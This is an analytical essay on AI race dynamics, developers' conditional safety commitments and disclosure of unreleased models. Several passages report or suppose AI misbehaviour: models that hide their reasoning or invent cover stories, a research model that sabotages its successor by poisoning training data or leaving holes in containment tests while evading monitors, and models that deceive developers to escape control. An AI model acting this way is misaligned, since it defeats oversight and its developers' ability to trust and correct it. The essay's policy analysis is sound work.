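Two firms that are both willing to stop can end the race in two ways. They can stop at an agreed moment without waiting for proof that the other has stopped, or one can stop first and the other can follow when it learns of this. Either way, a firm loses R − S, or 0.44 years of profit, if it stops and its rival never does.

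Firms that agree to stop together are each tempted to keep going until they have proof that the rival has stopped. A firm that keeps going until then avoids a loss of 0.44 if the rival never stops. But if the rival did stop as agreed, the firm prolongs the danger and lowers its own payoff by 1/r − W. Joint stopping therefore holds only if ℓ is at least (R − S)/(1/r − W).

If a firm's rival waits for proof before stopping, stopping first is worthwhile for the firm if ℓ is at least (R − S)/(F − R). The denominator is what the firm gains if its rival is willing to stop and follows.

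When the average lag is three years, these conditions create three regions of trust:

- **Low trust (p below 7.5%).** No willing firm ever stops, because its rival probably wouldn't follow. Disaster is certain.
- **Intermediate trust (p from 7.5% to 24%).** Willing firms may stop together at once, but racing forever is also an equilibrium. Neither will go first if it expects the other to wait.
- **High trust (p above 24%).** Stopping first is worthwhile against a rival that waits, so racing forever is no longer an equilibrium for certain. Two willing firms might still each hold out for the other, but the chance that neither ever stops is limited. If p is 50%, it is at most 10%.

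Doubt about a rival does more harm than slow news because it can rule out stopping altogether. Two firms that trust each other completely can always reach a good outcome, however slowly news travels between them. But when trust is low, even a firm that is willing to stop will keep going, whatever it expects the other to do.

### How faster news can prevent stopping

Faster news makes stopping first more attractive, because a willing rival follows sooner. But it also makes waiting for proof cheaper, which undermines an agreement to stop together. Suppose the odds are 0.09, so a firm thinks there is an 8.3% chance that its rival is willing. The table shows the average value of each plan in years of current profit:

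| Average lag | Stop together now | Wait for proof of the rival's stop | Stop first, with a rival that waits | Never stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 1 month | 1.51 | 1.87 | 1.43 | 1.18 |

Both of the first two plans assume that a willing rival stops now.

With a three-year lag, stopping together is worth more than waiting for proof (1.51 against 1.46), so willing firms can agree to stop and will keep to the agreement. With a one-year lag, waiting is worth more, so they won't keep to it. Stopping first is also worth less than never stopping (1.07 against 1.18). Every equilibrium therefore ends in disaster, although the firms have better information than with the three-year lag. With a one-month lag, stopping first is worth 1.43, so stopping is possible again for willing firms.

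According to the formulas, the bad range is about seven to 28 months. Cutting the average lag from three years to one would therefore make this race worse, but cutting it to one month would help.

At the short lag, stopping becomes possible again, but one firm has to go first, because a willing firm would still rather wait for proof that its rival has stopped than stop at the same time. The danger continues until the other firm learns of the first one's stop, which gives a 7.7% chance of disaster when the average lag is one month. With the three-year lag, two willing firms that stopped together faced no danger. The one-month lag also doesn't guarantee that either firm will stop, because each may hold out for the other. The paper's upper bound on the chance that two willing firms race forever is 38%.

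The example exaggerates the practical importance of this effect. If each firm has an 8.3% chance of being willing to stop, there is only a 0.7% chance that both are. In the other 99.3% of cases, at least one firm never stops, and disaster is certain regardless of the lag.

The effect can occur at higher levels of trust if the technology is less dangerous. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, it affects firms that think there is a 40% chance that their rival is willing, but only in a narrow range of average lags, from about 26 to 32 months. Because faster news can do harm in this model, there is reason to check how much rivals trust one another, but this doesn't justify secrecy in general.

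### More than two developers

If firms learn of each other's moves instantly, the limit on the race holds for any number of firms. But doubts about rivals add up as the number of rivals grows, as in the unilateralist's curse. A developer that is 90% sure that each of four independent rivals is willing to stop can be only 66% sure that all four are.

By September 2026, AI executives and researchers were asking governments and other outsiders to impose restraint on the whole field, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A rule that bound every company would restrain the field more than a pact between two of them.

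### Different views of the danger

Both firms in the model know the hazard exactly, while real developers have private and differing risk estimates. Fudenberg and Koh call a firm that never stops a "crazy type", but a sensible company that thought the danger was small would behave the same way. In the example, progress raises profits at a rate of 0.5 a year, so a rival that put the hazard at 0.45 instead of 1 would want to keep going even after everyone else had stopped.

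In this model, trust can therefore be understood partly as a belief about how dangerous a rival thinks the work is. If so, developers might do more to make stopping possible by sharing their reasons for thinking the work is dangerous than by reporting their pauses faster. A firm in the model learns nothing new about the hazard when it hears that its rival has stopped, but a real stop, like a delayed launch, could itself be a warning.

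The gain from stopping together also depends on how large the danger is. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* compares racing with coordination among three labs. Coordination lowers the probability of a catastrophe by 69 percentage points if development at full speed has a 75% chance of causing one, and by 21 points if that chance is 25%.

### When one developer is ahead

In *Racing to Ruin*, the firms start together and move at the same speed, so when one stops, its rival is about to reach a level that nobody has tried. Suppose instead that the leader is six months ahead and its rival is no faster. By the model's logic, the rival can work for six months after the leader stops before it reaches an untried level. If the rival learns within that time that the leader has stopped, and then stops too, the leader's decision has ended the danger completely.

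A clear leader could therefore stop more safely than one of two evenly matched developers, though it would lose its lead if the rival caught up before stopping. But it would have to know it was ahead. If rivals hide their internal models, a developer can't tell whether it is six months ahead or not ahead at all, so secrecy about capability can also make stopping harder.

### Pauses that can end

Fudenberg and Koh justify treating stops as permanent by arguing that restarting would be very costly for a company that had disbanded its teams and given up its infrastructure. AI companies' pauses have been much shorter. In July 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that a security incident had forced the company to pause model training, and by the end of August it was training a new model.

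A developer gives up less by pausing temporarily than by stopping for good, so it can risk pausing first and resume if nobody follows. But a pause also reassures rivals less, because they need to learn of a permanent stop only once, whereas news of a pause goes out of date as soon as the developer can restart.

Fudenberg and Koh allow for such pauses in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, safety research advances at a constant speed g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Danger arises only when a firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, and it lasts until the research catches up, even if both firms pause. So existing systems can remain dangerous after development stops, a possibility that *Racing to Ruin* rules out.

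### Stopping in public and continuing in secret

*Racing to Ruin* assumes that news of a stop is always true. A real developer could announce a pause and keep working on an internal model. Its announcement would then be cheap talk, like Khrushchev's boasts about missiles, except that the developer would be understating its activity rather than exaggerating it.

If both sides agree that the danger is very high, neither has much reason to fake a pause. In the example with a hazard of 1, a firm whose rival has really stopped gets 10 by stopping too, but only 1/(r + λ − α), or 1.67, by going on alone until disaster strikes. A firm that believed the hazard was 0.45 would instead value going on alone at 20, if it could profit from its progress without its rival finding out. The developers least worried about the danger are therefore the most likely to fake a pause.

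A company can earn little from a model it keeps hidden, so the temptation is the lead it can build in secret. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives the size of that lead for two firms that are supposed to keep pace with safety research. Each firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed time, L, until it deploys the result. By secretly working at full speed, a firm can gain a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can react, where g is the pace of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If safety research advances at half that speed and progress stays hidden for six months, the cheater gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. The rival then races too but never catches up.

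The delay that firms can tolerate depends heavily on the danger. Suppose that safety research moves at half speed, α and β are 0.5 and 0.25 as before, r is 0.3, and the hazard is constant whenever technology is ahead of safety. The formulas then give these limits:

| Hazard a year when technology is ahead of safety | Longest delay at which both firms can keep to the safe pace |
|---|---|
| Below 0.125 | None, even with instant news |
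| 0.13 | About 3 months |
| 0.15 | About 14 months |
| 0.20 | About 4.5 years |
| 0.25 or more | Any delay |

Raising the hazard slightly, from 0.13 to 0.15, lengthens the tolerable delay by almost a year. Nobody can measure the hazard of AI development this precisely, so nobody can say how quickly developers would need to detect cheating for a pause to hold. A shorter delay also makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Racing remains an equilibrium when progress is hidden for any length of time, however short, so each firm must still expect the other to hold back.

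Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside a company could shorten the delay. Their task would be harder than confirming that the company has a powerful model, which it can show once. To show that it isn't secretly building a better one, the company would have to let others keep checking.

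## Safety commitments that depend on what rivals do

Two leading AI companies have made safety commitments that depend on their competitors. Anthropic has promised to delay dangerous work if it is clearly ahead, or if its closest rivals are all being careful. In 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safety requirements if a rival was careless. To apply these rules, each company has to judge how capable or careful its competitors are, using information that they mostly keep private.

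### The promise Anthropic dropped

In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. According to a passage quoted in PC Gamer, the rules implicitly required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

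Anthropic could apply that rule using only facts about its own models and safeguards, but even those had become hard to establish. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the policy's thresholds for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required judgements that were "more subjective than we would like".

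Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the unconditional promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If careful developers paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace of development and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

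The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic plans to log and analyse all its critical development work, run ambitious security projects and test its models' alignment systematically. It recommends that every company developing such models make a strong argument that neither a hostile state nor the company's own chief executive could use them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations if other companies don't.

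### Three promises about competitors

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the situations in which Anthropic will go beyond its own plan. This version took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

If Anthropic has developed a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

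Another commitment applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' precautions, as far as it can judge them, and will delay its work until it can do so.

The last commitment concerns individual precautions. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, and Anthropic could adopt something similar at no greater cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up. It does not promise to delay anything in the meantime.

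No scenario covers a careless competitor that is level with Anthropic or just behind. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but it has not promised to. In the race models, a leader cuts safety most when it knows its rival is close, and it is careful even without a promise when it knows it is far ahead. So the promise about being in the lead applies mainly when Anthropic would have the least reason to break it.

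Anthropic concedes that it will often lack "enough information to determine that the relevant scenario applies", in which case it will use its best judgement. The policy doesn't specify how many months "soon" means, or how sure Anthropic must be before its evidence is "clear".

### Whether the promises apply now

Anthropic calls a model highly capable if it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. The company's models cross it if they can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. They also cross it if AI progress doubles in speed, so that one year brings as much as two would have before, as long as automation plausibly caused much of the doubling and further acceleration seems likely. If progress normally multiplied the effective scale of training by nine each year, for example, doubled progress would multiply it by 81.

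The company has revised this definition twice since February. In July, it decided that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. According to a document dated 9 November, its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though Anthropic was unsure. The company may therefore be about to develop a highly capable model, which would satisfy half the condition for the promise about being in the lead. It told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

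Anthropic probably can't meet the other half of the condition, clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a similar model, unless "soon" means within weeks. Amodei wrote on 30 November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Anthropic delayed its next training run anyway. Amodei said the company wanted at least six more weeks to secure the model's weights (the numbers that define it) and improve its alignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, and is moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work. Amodei called the delay proactive, and neither article connects it to Appendix A.

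### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

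A model needs adequate safeguards before release if it has "High" capability, meaning it could make existing routes to severe harm easier. If its capability is "Critical", meaning it could open up new routes to severe harm, it also needs them during development.

It is unclear whether the clause will survive OpenAI's current revisions to the framework. The company was still using the framework's thresholds in August 2026, when *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early signs that its upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level for hacking. But *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the framework. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning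 run could continue, and said a framework to codify such practices was still in preparation. That requirement concerns the safety of OpenAI's own training, and a careless rival might or might not still be grounds for relaxing it.

Anthropic's extra promises apply only when it has strong evidence about its rivals, so their secrecy tends to release it from those promises. Secrecy tends to keep OpenAI's requirements in place, because OpenAI needs evidence about a rival before it can relax them. OpenAI's condition is also easier to check because it concerns a released system, which others can test, but this means it doesn't cover a rival that is careless with an internal model.

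### If several companies adopted the same rule

Suppose two companies both promised to match careful rivals, as Anthropic does. If both were careful and could show it, neither could relax without breaking its promise. But if both were careless, the promise wouldn't require either to improve. Similarly, the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model may either stop together or race forever.

Suppose that both companies had OpenAI's clause instead. Only the more careful company could use it, and only while it remained the more careful one. If they judged each other correctly, they could not lead each other to keep weakening their safeguards. But each sees all its own precautions and only some of its rival's, so both might sincerely believe they were the more careful, even as each relaxed its safeguards in response to the other.

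### What happens when a company misjudges its rivals

A mistake about a rival can make a company either less careful or more careful than its rule intends:

| Rule | What the company needs to know | Mistake that makes it less careful | Mistake that makes it more careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic delays if it is clearly ahead | How soon any rival will have a highly capable model | Overestimating a rival's capability | Underestimating a rival's capability |
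| Anthropic matches careful rivals | Which rivals are close, and how careful each one is | Underestimating a rival's safety level | Overestimating a rival's safety level |
| Anthropic catches up with better safeguards | How well a rival's safeguard works and what it costs | Underestimating the safeguard | Overestimating the safeguard |
| OpenAI may relax if a rival is careless | How dangerous and how well protected a rival's released system is | Underestimating the rival's safeguards | Overestimating the rival's safeguards |

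How often each mistake happens depends on how much evidence a developer demands. Suppose a developer has an even chance of being well ahead of its only rival, and has three independent signs of the rival's progress, each of which is right 80% of the time. It can be 98% sure that it is well ahead if all three signs point that way, and 80% sure if only two do.

If "clear evidence" means being at least 95% sure, the developer delays only when all three signs indicate that it is ahead. It then fails to delay in 49% of the cases where it is ahead, and delays by mistake in 0.8% of the cases where it isn't. If it delayed whenever it was more likely than not to be ahead, both error rates would be about 10%.

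The standard is harder to meet when there are more rivals. To be 95% sure that none of four independent rivals will soon have such a model, a developer must put each rival's chance of having one at about 1.3% or less. A developer can seldom be that sure about a rival whose best models it has never seen.

Demanding strong evidence before delaying makes sense if the worst mistake is to hold back alone. But Anthropic's promise to delay ends when it stops believing it has a significant lead, so if it underestimates a rival, it loses only the time it takes to notice. That loss could still be serious, since six weeks is half of a three-month lead. Overestimating a rival could be worse, because the developer might rush into a disaster when it had time to be careful. This suggests that a lower standard than "clear evidence" would be safer, at least while a delay is easy to end.

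A developer might notice its mistake late. In its November filings, Anthropic told investors that it had previously identified a significant acceleration in its own development only after it happened. Anthropic has far less information about its competitors' development.

### What outsiders can see of a rival's safety

To match its rivals' precautions, a developer has to know what they are. It can test the safeguards on a rival's released models by trying to break them, but for the rival's internal precautions it relies largely on what the rival chooses to publish.

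Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the dangers it has considered, the evidence about its models, its safeguards and whether it judges that the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August makes its case on misalignment with eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and describes how the company monitors its own use of its models. A competitor could learn a lot about Anthropic's methods from this report, but would have to trust Anthropic that they work as described.

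Anthropic can redact trade secrets and dangerous details from its reports. If a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that readers can't meaningfully judge its conclusions, an outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish a critique. The reviewer can't have a financial interest in Anthropic and may disagree with the company, but can't reveal confidential information.

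METR's work on Anthropic's research shows the limits of this arrangement. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. But much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it. A rival that reads only the public version can see that the redacted evidence exists but can't interpret it for itself.

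Companies sometimes disclose the resources a precaution requires. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. Rivals can get some idea of OpenAI's effort from this figure, but not of how often the monitoring catches a dangerous act.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores how much AI companies disclose about their models, including their data, computing and effects. In the December 2025 edition, the average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and xAI 14. The index measures only disclosure, so a company with careless practices could still score high by describing them fully.

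The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which experts grade companies' safety practices. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and DeepSeek got Ds. The experts work from public information and companies' survey answers, so they can miss good or bad practices that a company keeps private.

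Anthropic's promise to match its close competitors requires establishing that every one of them has contained the risk of catastrophe, which neither index could do. The low scores also suggest that some competitors publish too little for outsiders to judge whether they have contained it.

### Whether a lone pause would achieve anything

Anthropic defends conditional promises by arguing that a developer that pauses alone achieves little. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, the company conceded in June 2026 that one developer could pause more easily than several, but argued that pausing alone would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going. A meaningful pause would need several well-resourced developers to agree on when it would start and end and who would oversee it.

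This argument is stronger against a long pause than a short delay. Anthropic has now chosen a short delay without any promise from its rivals. It is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model in research to improve the next. Amodei wants a law requiring every company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model this way. Anthropic is therefore willing to wait alone for roughly a sixth to a quarter as long as it would if its rivals had to wait too.

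Delaying may also cost less than companies fear. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. But rumours of an encryption breakthrough at the company had spread that weekend, so investors may have been responding to more than the delay.

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, offers a different defence in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It argues that a company should be honest about its constraints rather than maintain a promise that it won't honour in practice. But GovAI also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, which would strengthen Anthropic's argument for conditional promises.

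### Whether an uncheckable promise binds anyone

A promise may not restrain a company at all if outsiders cannot check whether its condition has been met. Anthropic decides for itself whether its evidence about competitors is clear, and it can rewrite the policy. If it went ahead with a dangerous model, outsiders could not tell whether it had broken its promise or had honestly concluded that a rival was close.

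The policy partly protects against this. If Anthropic thinks AI systems like its own pose a high risk, and justifies going ahead partly because rivals pose a similar danger, its Risk Report must explain what it knows about those rivals' capabilities and safeguards. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must also approve the report. At least 200 employees see the full version, and staff can report violations anonymously.

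These rules make it harder for executives to invent a threatening rival without anyone noticing, but they don't help an honest board that knows little about its competitors. Roughly once a year, an outside firm will check whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its judgements were right.

Rivals could supply some of the missing evidence. Anthropic says its promises may help prevent a race to the bottom if other developers "invest in legible demonstrations" of their safety. A competitor that proved it was careful would bring Anthropic closer to having to match it, which gives careful companies a reason to share such evidence. But the promise would not apply if even one close competitor shared none.

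In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also argues that companies can raise each other's standards without formal conditions, a process he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that, almost without fail, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it.

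Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but points out that candidates may name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much the practice mattered. His larger objection is that Anthropic's lead also encourages others to race towards more powerful AI. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, but argues that a leader has more influence over everyone's standards. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic could set an example from second place, and that even its best practices are far from adequate.

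OpenAI has proposed replacing separate promises with common rules, under which no frontier developer could pass a shared capability threshold without showing that it had adequate safeguards. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that each company would then know more clearly what its rivals had to do. A company would no longer have to work out whether a rival's position triggered its own promise, but it would still need to know whether the rival was obeying the rules.

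## Unreleased models: whether to tell the public, regulators or no one

Conditional promises like Anthropic's depend on how capable a rival's best models are, but outsiders often can't use those models. In *AI employees sound alarm*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills that many employees no longer think it is safe to release the strongest models. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some think the companies should stop training new ones.

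The companies' own test scores and loss figures suggest a gap of only a few months, though either company may have omitted stronger models. But a few months can matter a great deal when progress is fast. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven for more than 150 years.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast about AI, expects the gap between internal and released models to widen. As progress speeds up, the same number of months covers a larger difference in ability. Patel argues that releasing a model also slows development of the next one, because it takes work that internal use doesn't need, such as building filters against misuse, making agreements with cloud partners and training the model to design slides. If each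 release put another group of office workers out of a job, companies might also fear a backlash that they could avoid by keeping their models private.

Customers may also matter less to these companies than they used to. Patel cites a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness. In the passage reproduced in *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), the fund estimates that Anthropic's own use of Claude is roughly a third of the world total, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year, and that training, experiments and internal use take up more than 70% of Anthropic's computing. If this investor's estimates are right, Anthropic could keep its best model to itself and still use it heavily.

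A developer with such a model can tell different audiences about it, and each choice gives rivals something different:

| Who learns about the model | What they can check for themselves | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| The public, through a release | What the model can do and how easily its safeguards fail | The same, and it can copy the model's answers |
| Regulators, through a confidential report | Very little | Nothing, unless the report leaks or the regulator acts on it |
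| Inspectors inside the company | Capability, precautions and whether work has stopped | Nothing, unless the inspectors reveal it |
| No one | Nothing | Whatever staff, thieves and published results give away |

### Releasing a model before it builds the next one

Amodei wants a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build its successor. Patel would also require that the public has been able to use the model for at least 90 days first. For example, Anthropic couldn't use Mythos for its own AI research unless Fable, the version for general use, was already available. A developer could still take time to build safeguards before the release, and it wouldn't have to release every model it trained.

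Patel mainly argues that a company that doesn't trust a model with the public should trust it even less to build its successor. A model doing AI research could poison the training data of later models, or leave holes in the test environments meant to contain them. If the company's monitors can't catch the model helping someone make a biological weapon, they probably can't catch this sabotage either.

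He also expects public use to help developers find and correct flaws in their models' alignment. Governments and voters would see what AI could do, it would be harder for any one company to gather too much power, and developers would race less.

Patel goes too far in claiming that the problems a developer must solve before a public release are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build its successor. A public model faces millions of strangers, some of whom will try prompt after prompt until it helps them do harm. An internal model works for vetted employees, so a filter that a determined criminal could get past may be good enough. The claim holds better for safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour. Mills's sources reported that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for it. Such a model is more dangerous when writing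 its successor's training code than when answering customers' questions.

It is also unclear how much 90 days without trouble would prove. AdamYedidia found most of Patel's essay convincing but doubted that a trouble-free release would be strong evidence that a model was safe to use for self-improvement. Patel also suggests that released models might refuse to do frontier machine-learning research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use them for it. That would weaken the evidence further, because the public would never see the model doing the work it was about to start inside the company. A model inclined to sabotage AI research could pass the trial without ever having the chance to do so.

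The wait might not slow progress much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put Amodei's rule into a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted delayed it by 37 days. The effect was small because researchers kept using their previous AI model, which was only slightly weaker. Amodei had written that slowing down could greatly reduce the danger if it bought an extra year or two. Patel's version would add the time needed to prepare each model for public release.

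### Misuse, copying and pursuit

Even very reliable safeguards have many chances to fail once a model is public. If attackers made a million attempts in 90 days and each had one chance in ten million of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 10%. That risk may be tolerable for a stolen password, but not for a biological weapon. Patel proposes that a developer delay releasing the model, and therefore using it for its own research, until the safeguards are good enough. If they never are, the rule would bar the developer from using that model to build another.

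Rivals could also copy some of the model's ability through distillation, in which they send it a large number of questions and train their own weaker model to reproduce its answers. They don't need access to the stronger model's weights.

In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek showed how well distillation can work when it distilled its own reasoning model, R1, using about 800,000 examples. One of the resulting models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning, without R1's answers, solved 47%. However, DeepSeek could see every step of R1's reasoning, while companies such as OpenAI generally hide most of their models' reasoning from users.

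Rivals could still distill a released model that refused to do AI research, by training on its answers about ordinary programming or mathematics. For 90 days, they could do this while the model's own developer was not yet allowed to use it for research. The law could forbid such distillation at home but would be hard to enforce abroad. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei calling for the United States to "crack down on distillation", limit chip exports and block China's remote access to data centres.

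A release also shows rivals exactly how strong the model is. If American frontier companies are usually within a few months of one another, as Amodei thinks, a release would often reveal that the race is close and might prompt rivals to try to catch up.

But Patel's rule would reduce what a pursuer could gain, because a company that hurried to build a stronger model would still have to release it and wait 90 days before using it to build another. Companies would also have less reason to fear that a rival was secretly several generations ahead.

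That reassurance depends on everyone obeying the rule, and the public can't check whether they do. People outside a company can see which models it sells, but not whether it is already using a stronger, undisclosed model to help build the next one.

A developer can tell the public about a model without releasing it, as OpenAI did when it published the loss of an internal model. Rivals can't distil a model from its loss. Don't Worry About the Vase thanked OpenAI for publishing its record "at a real cost to itself". But the public can't learn from a loss figure whether the model lies to its users or how well the company controls it.

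### What California and the European Union require

Regulators already receive some confidential information about internal models. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply to developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million.

These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model they use internally will get around human oversight. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The office must limit access to staff who need the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public-records law, so a rival can read the framework but not the assessments.

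The law also requires a public report on each new frontier model, but only when the developer releases it. The developer can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, as long as it describes what kind of information it removed and why.

A developer must separately report a serious incident to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This duty applies to internal models too.

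SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This makes a developer's public claims somewhat more credible than they would be without a penalty, although the maximum of $1 million per violation is tiny for the largest companies.

The law's larger weakness is its threshold. SB 53 does not treat a model below the threshold as a frontier model, however capable it is, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it. From 2027, a state agency must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year.

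The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass this level, which can be well before release. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which has them give the Commission's AI Office a full report on a model's risks and safeguards by the time the model goes on the market. The public gets at most a summary, and the Act requires officials to keep the information they receive confidential.

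The Act is less clear about models that never reach the market. One of its explanatory passages exempts a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models posing systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A model used only to help build other models could fall under either the exemption or the statement about systemic risk.

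OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one company interprets both sets of rules. OpenAI applies its risk assessments to models it has released and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the danger is that a model will get around oversight. Every six months it decides whether to update the report on its most capable models, and it can skip an update if it plans to release a stronger model within a month. Regulators who rely on these reports could therefore know very little about the model OpenAI currently uses to write its code, even if they know a good deal about an older one it has released.

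### What Amodei's plan and two bills would add

Under SB 53, California learns about internal models from the companies' own summaries and has no power to test the models or stop their use. Amodei's plan would change both. According to Stanton, companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents, sharing the most sensitive details only with regulators or independent evaluators.

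Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test each frontier model for dangers including biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to the public, the government could stop the company from training it or using it internally, as well as from releasing it. Amodei wants a clear administrative procedure for such decisions to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

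Being open about these decisions would conflict with keeping the model confidential. If a regulator announced that it had blocked an internal model for being too good at hacking, every rival would learn roughly how far the developer had got. The announcement would be a safety warning like Anthropic's about Mythos, except that the developer would not have chosen to make it. A regulator could avoid this by publishing its reasons later. It could also leave out the company's name, but there are so few frontier developers that rivals could often guess which one it was.

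Evaluators would also work inside each company with "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and that a White House accord on superintelligence has encouraged the rest of the industry to do something similar.

Two bills before the US Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. These evaluators matter more for internal models, because a rule about release does not by itself cover a model that a company never releases. But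 most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

Amodei also wants any federal law to set a minimum and let states go further in most areas, and Mowshowitz supports this. California officials would then keep receiving their own reports, so more government offices would have the same confidential information.

### Leaks from regulators

Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each agency that held a secret had an independent 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, sharing it with ten agencies would create about an 18% chance of a leak that year.

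*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International* (Thurnherr, 2025) examines this risk for government AI safety institutes, which test companies' models and cooperate across borders. Thurnherr counts pre-release test results and access to the model itself among the most sensitive information. Leaked results could point rivals towards research they had not thought promising. Criminals could also use testers' methods for bringing out a model's dangerous abilities.

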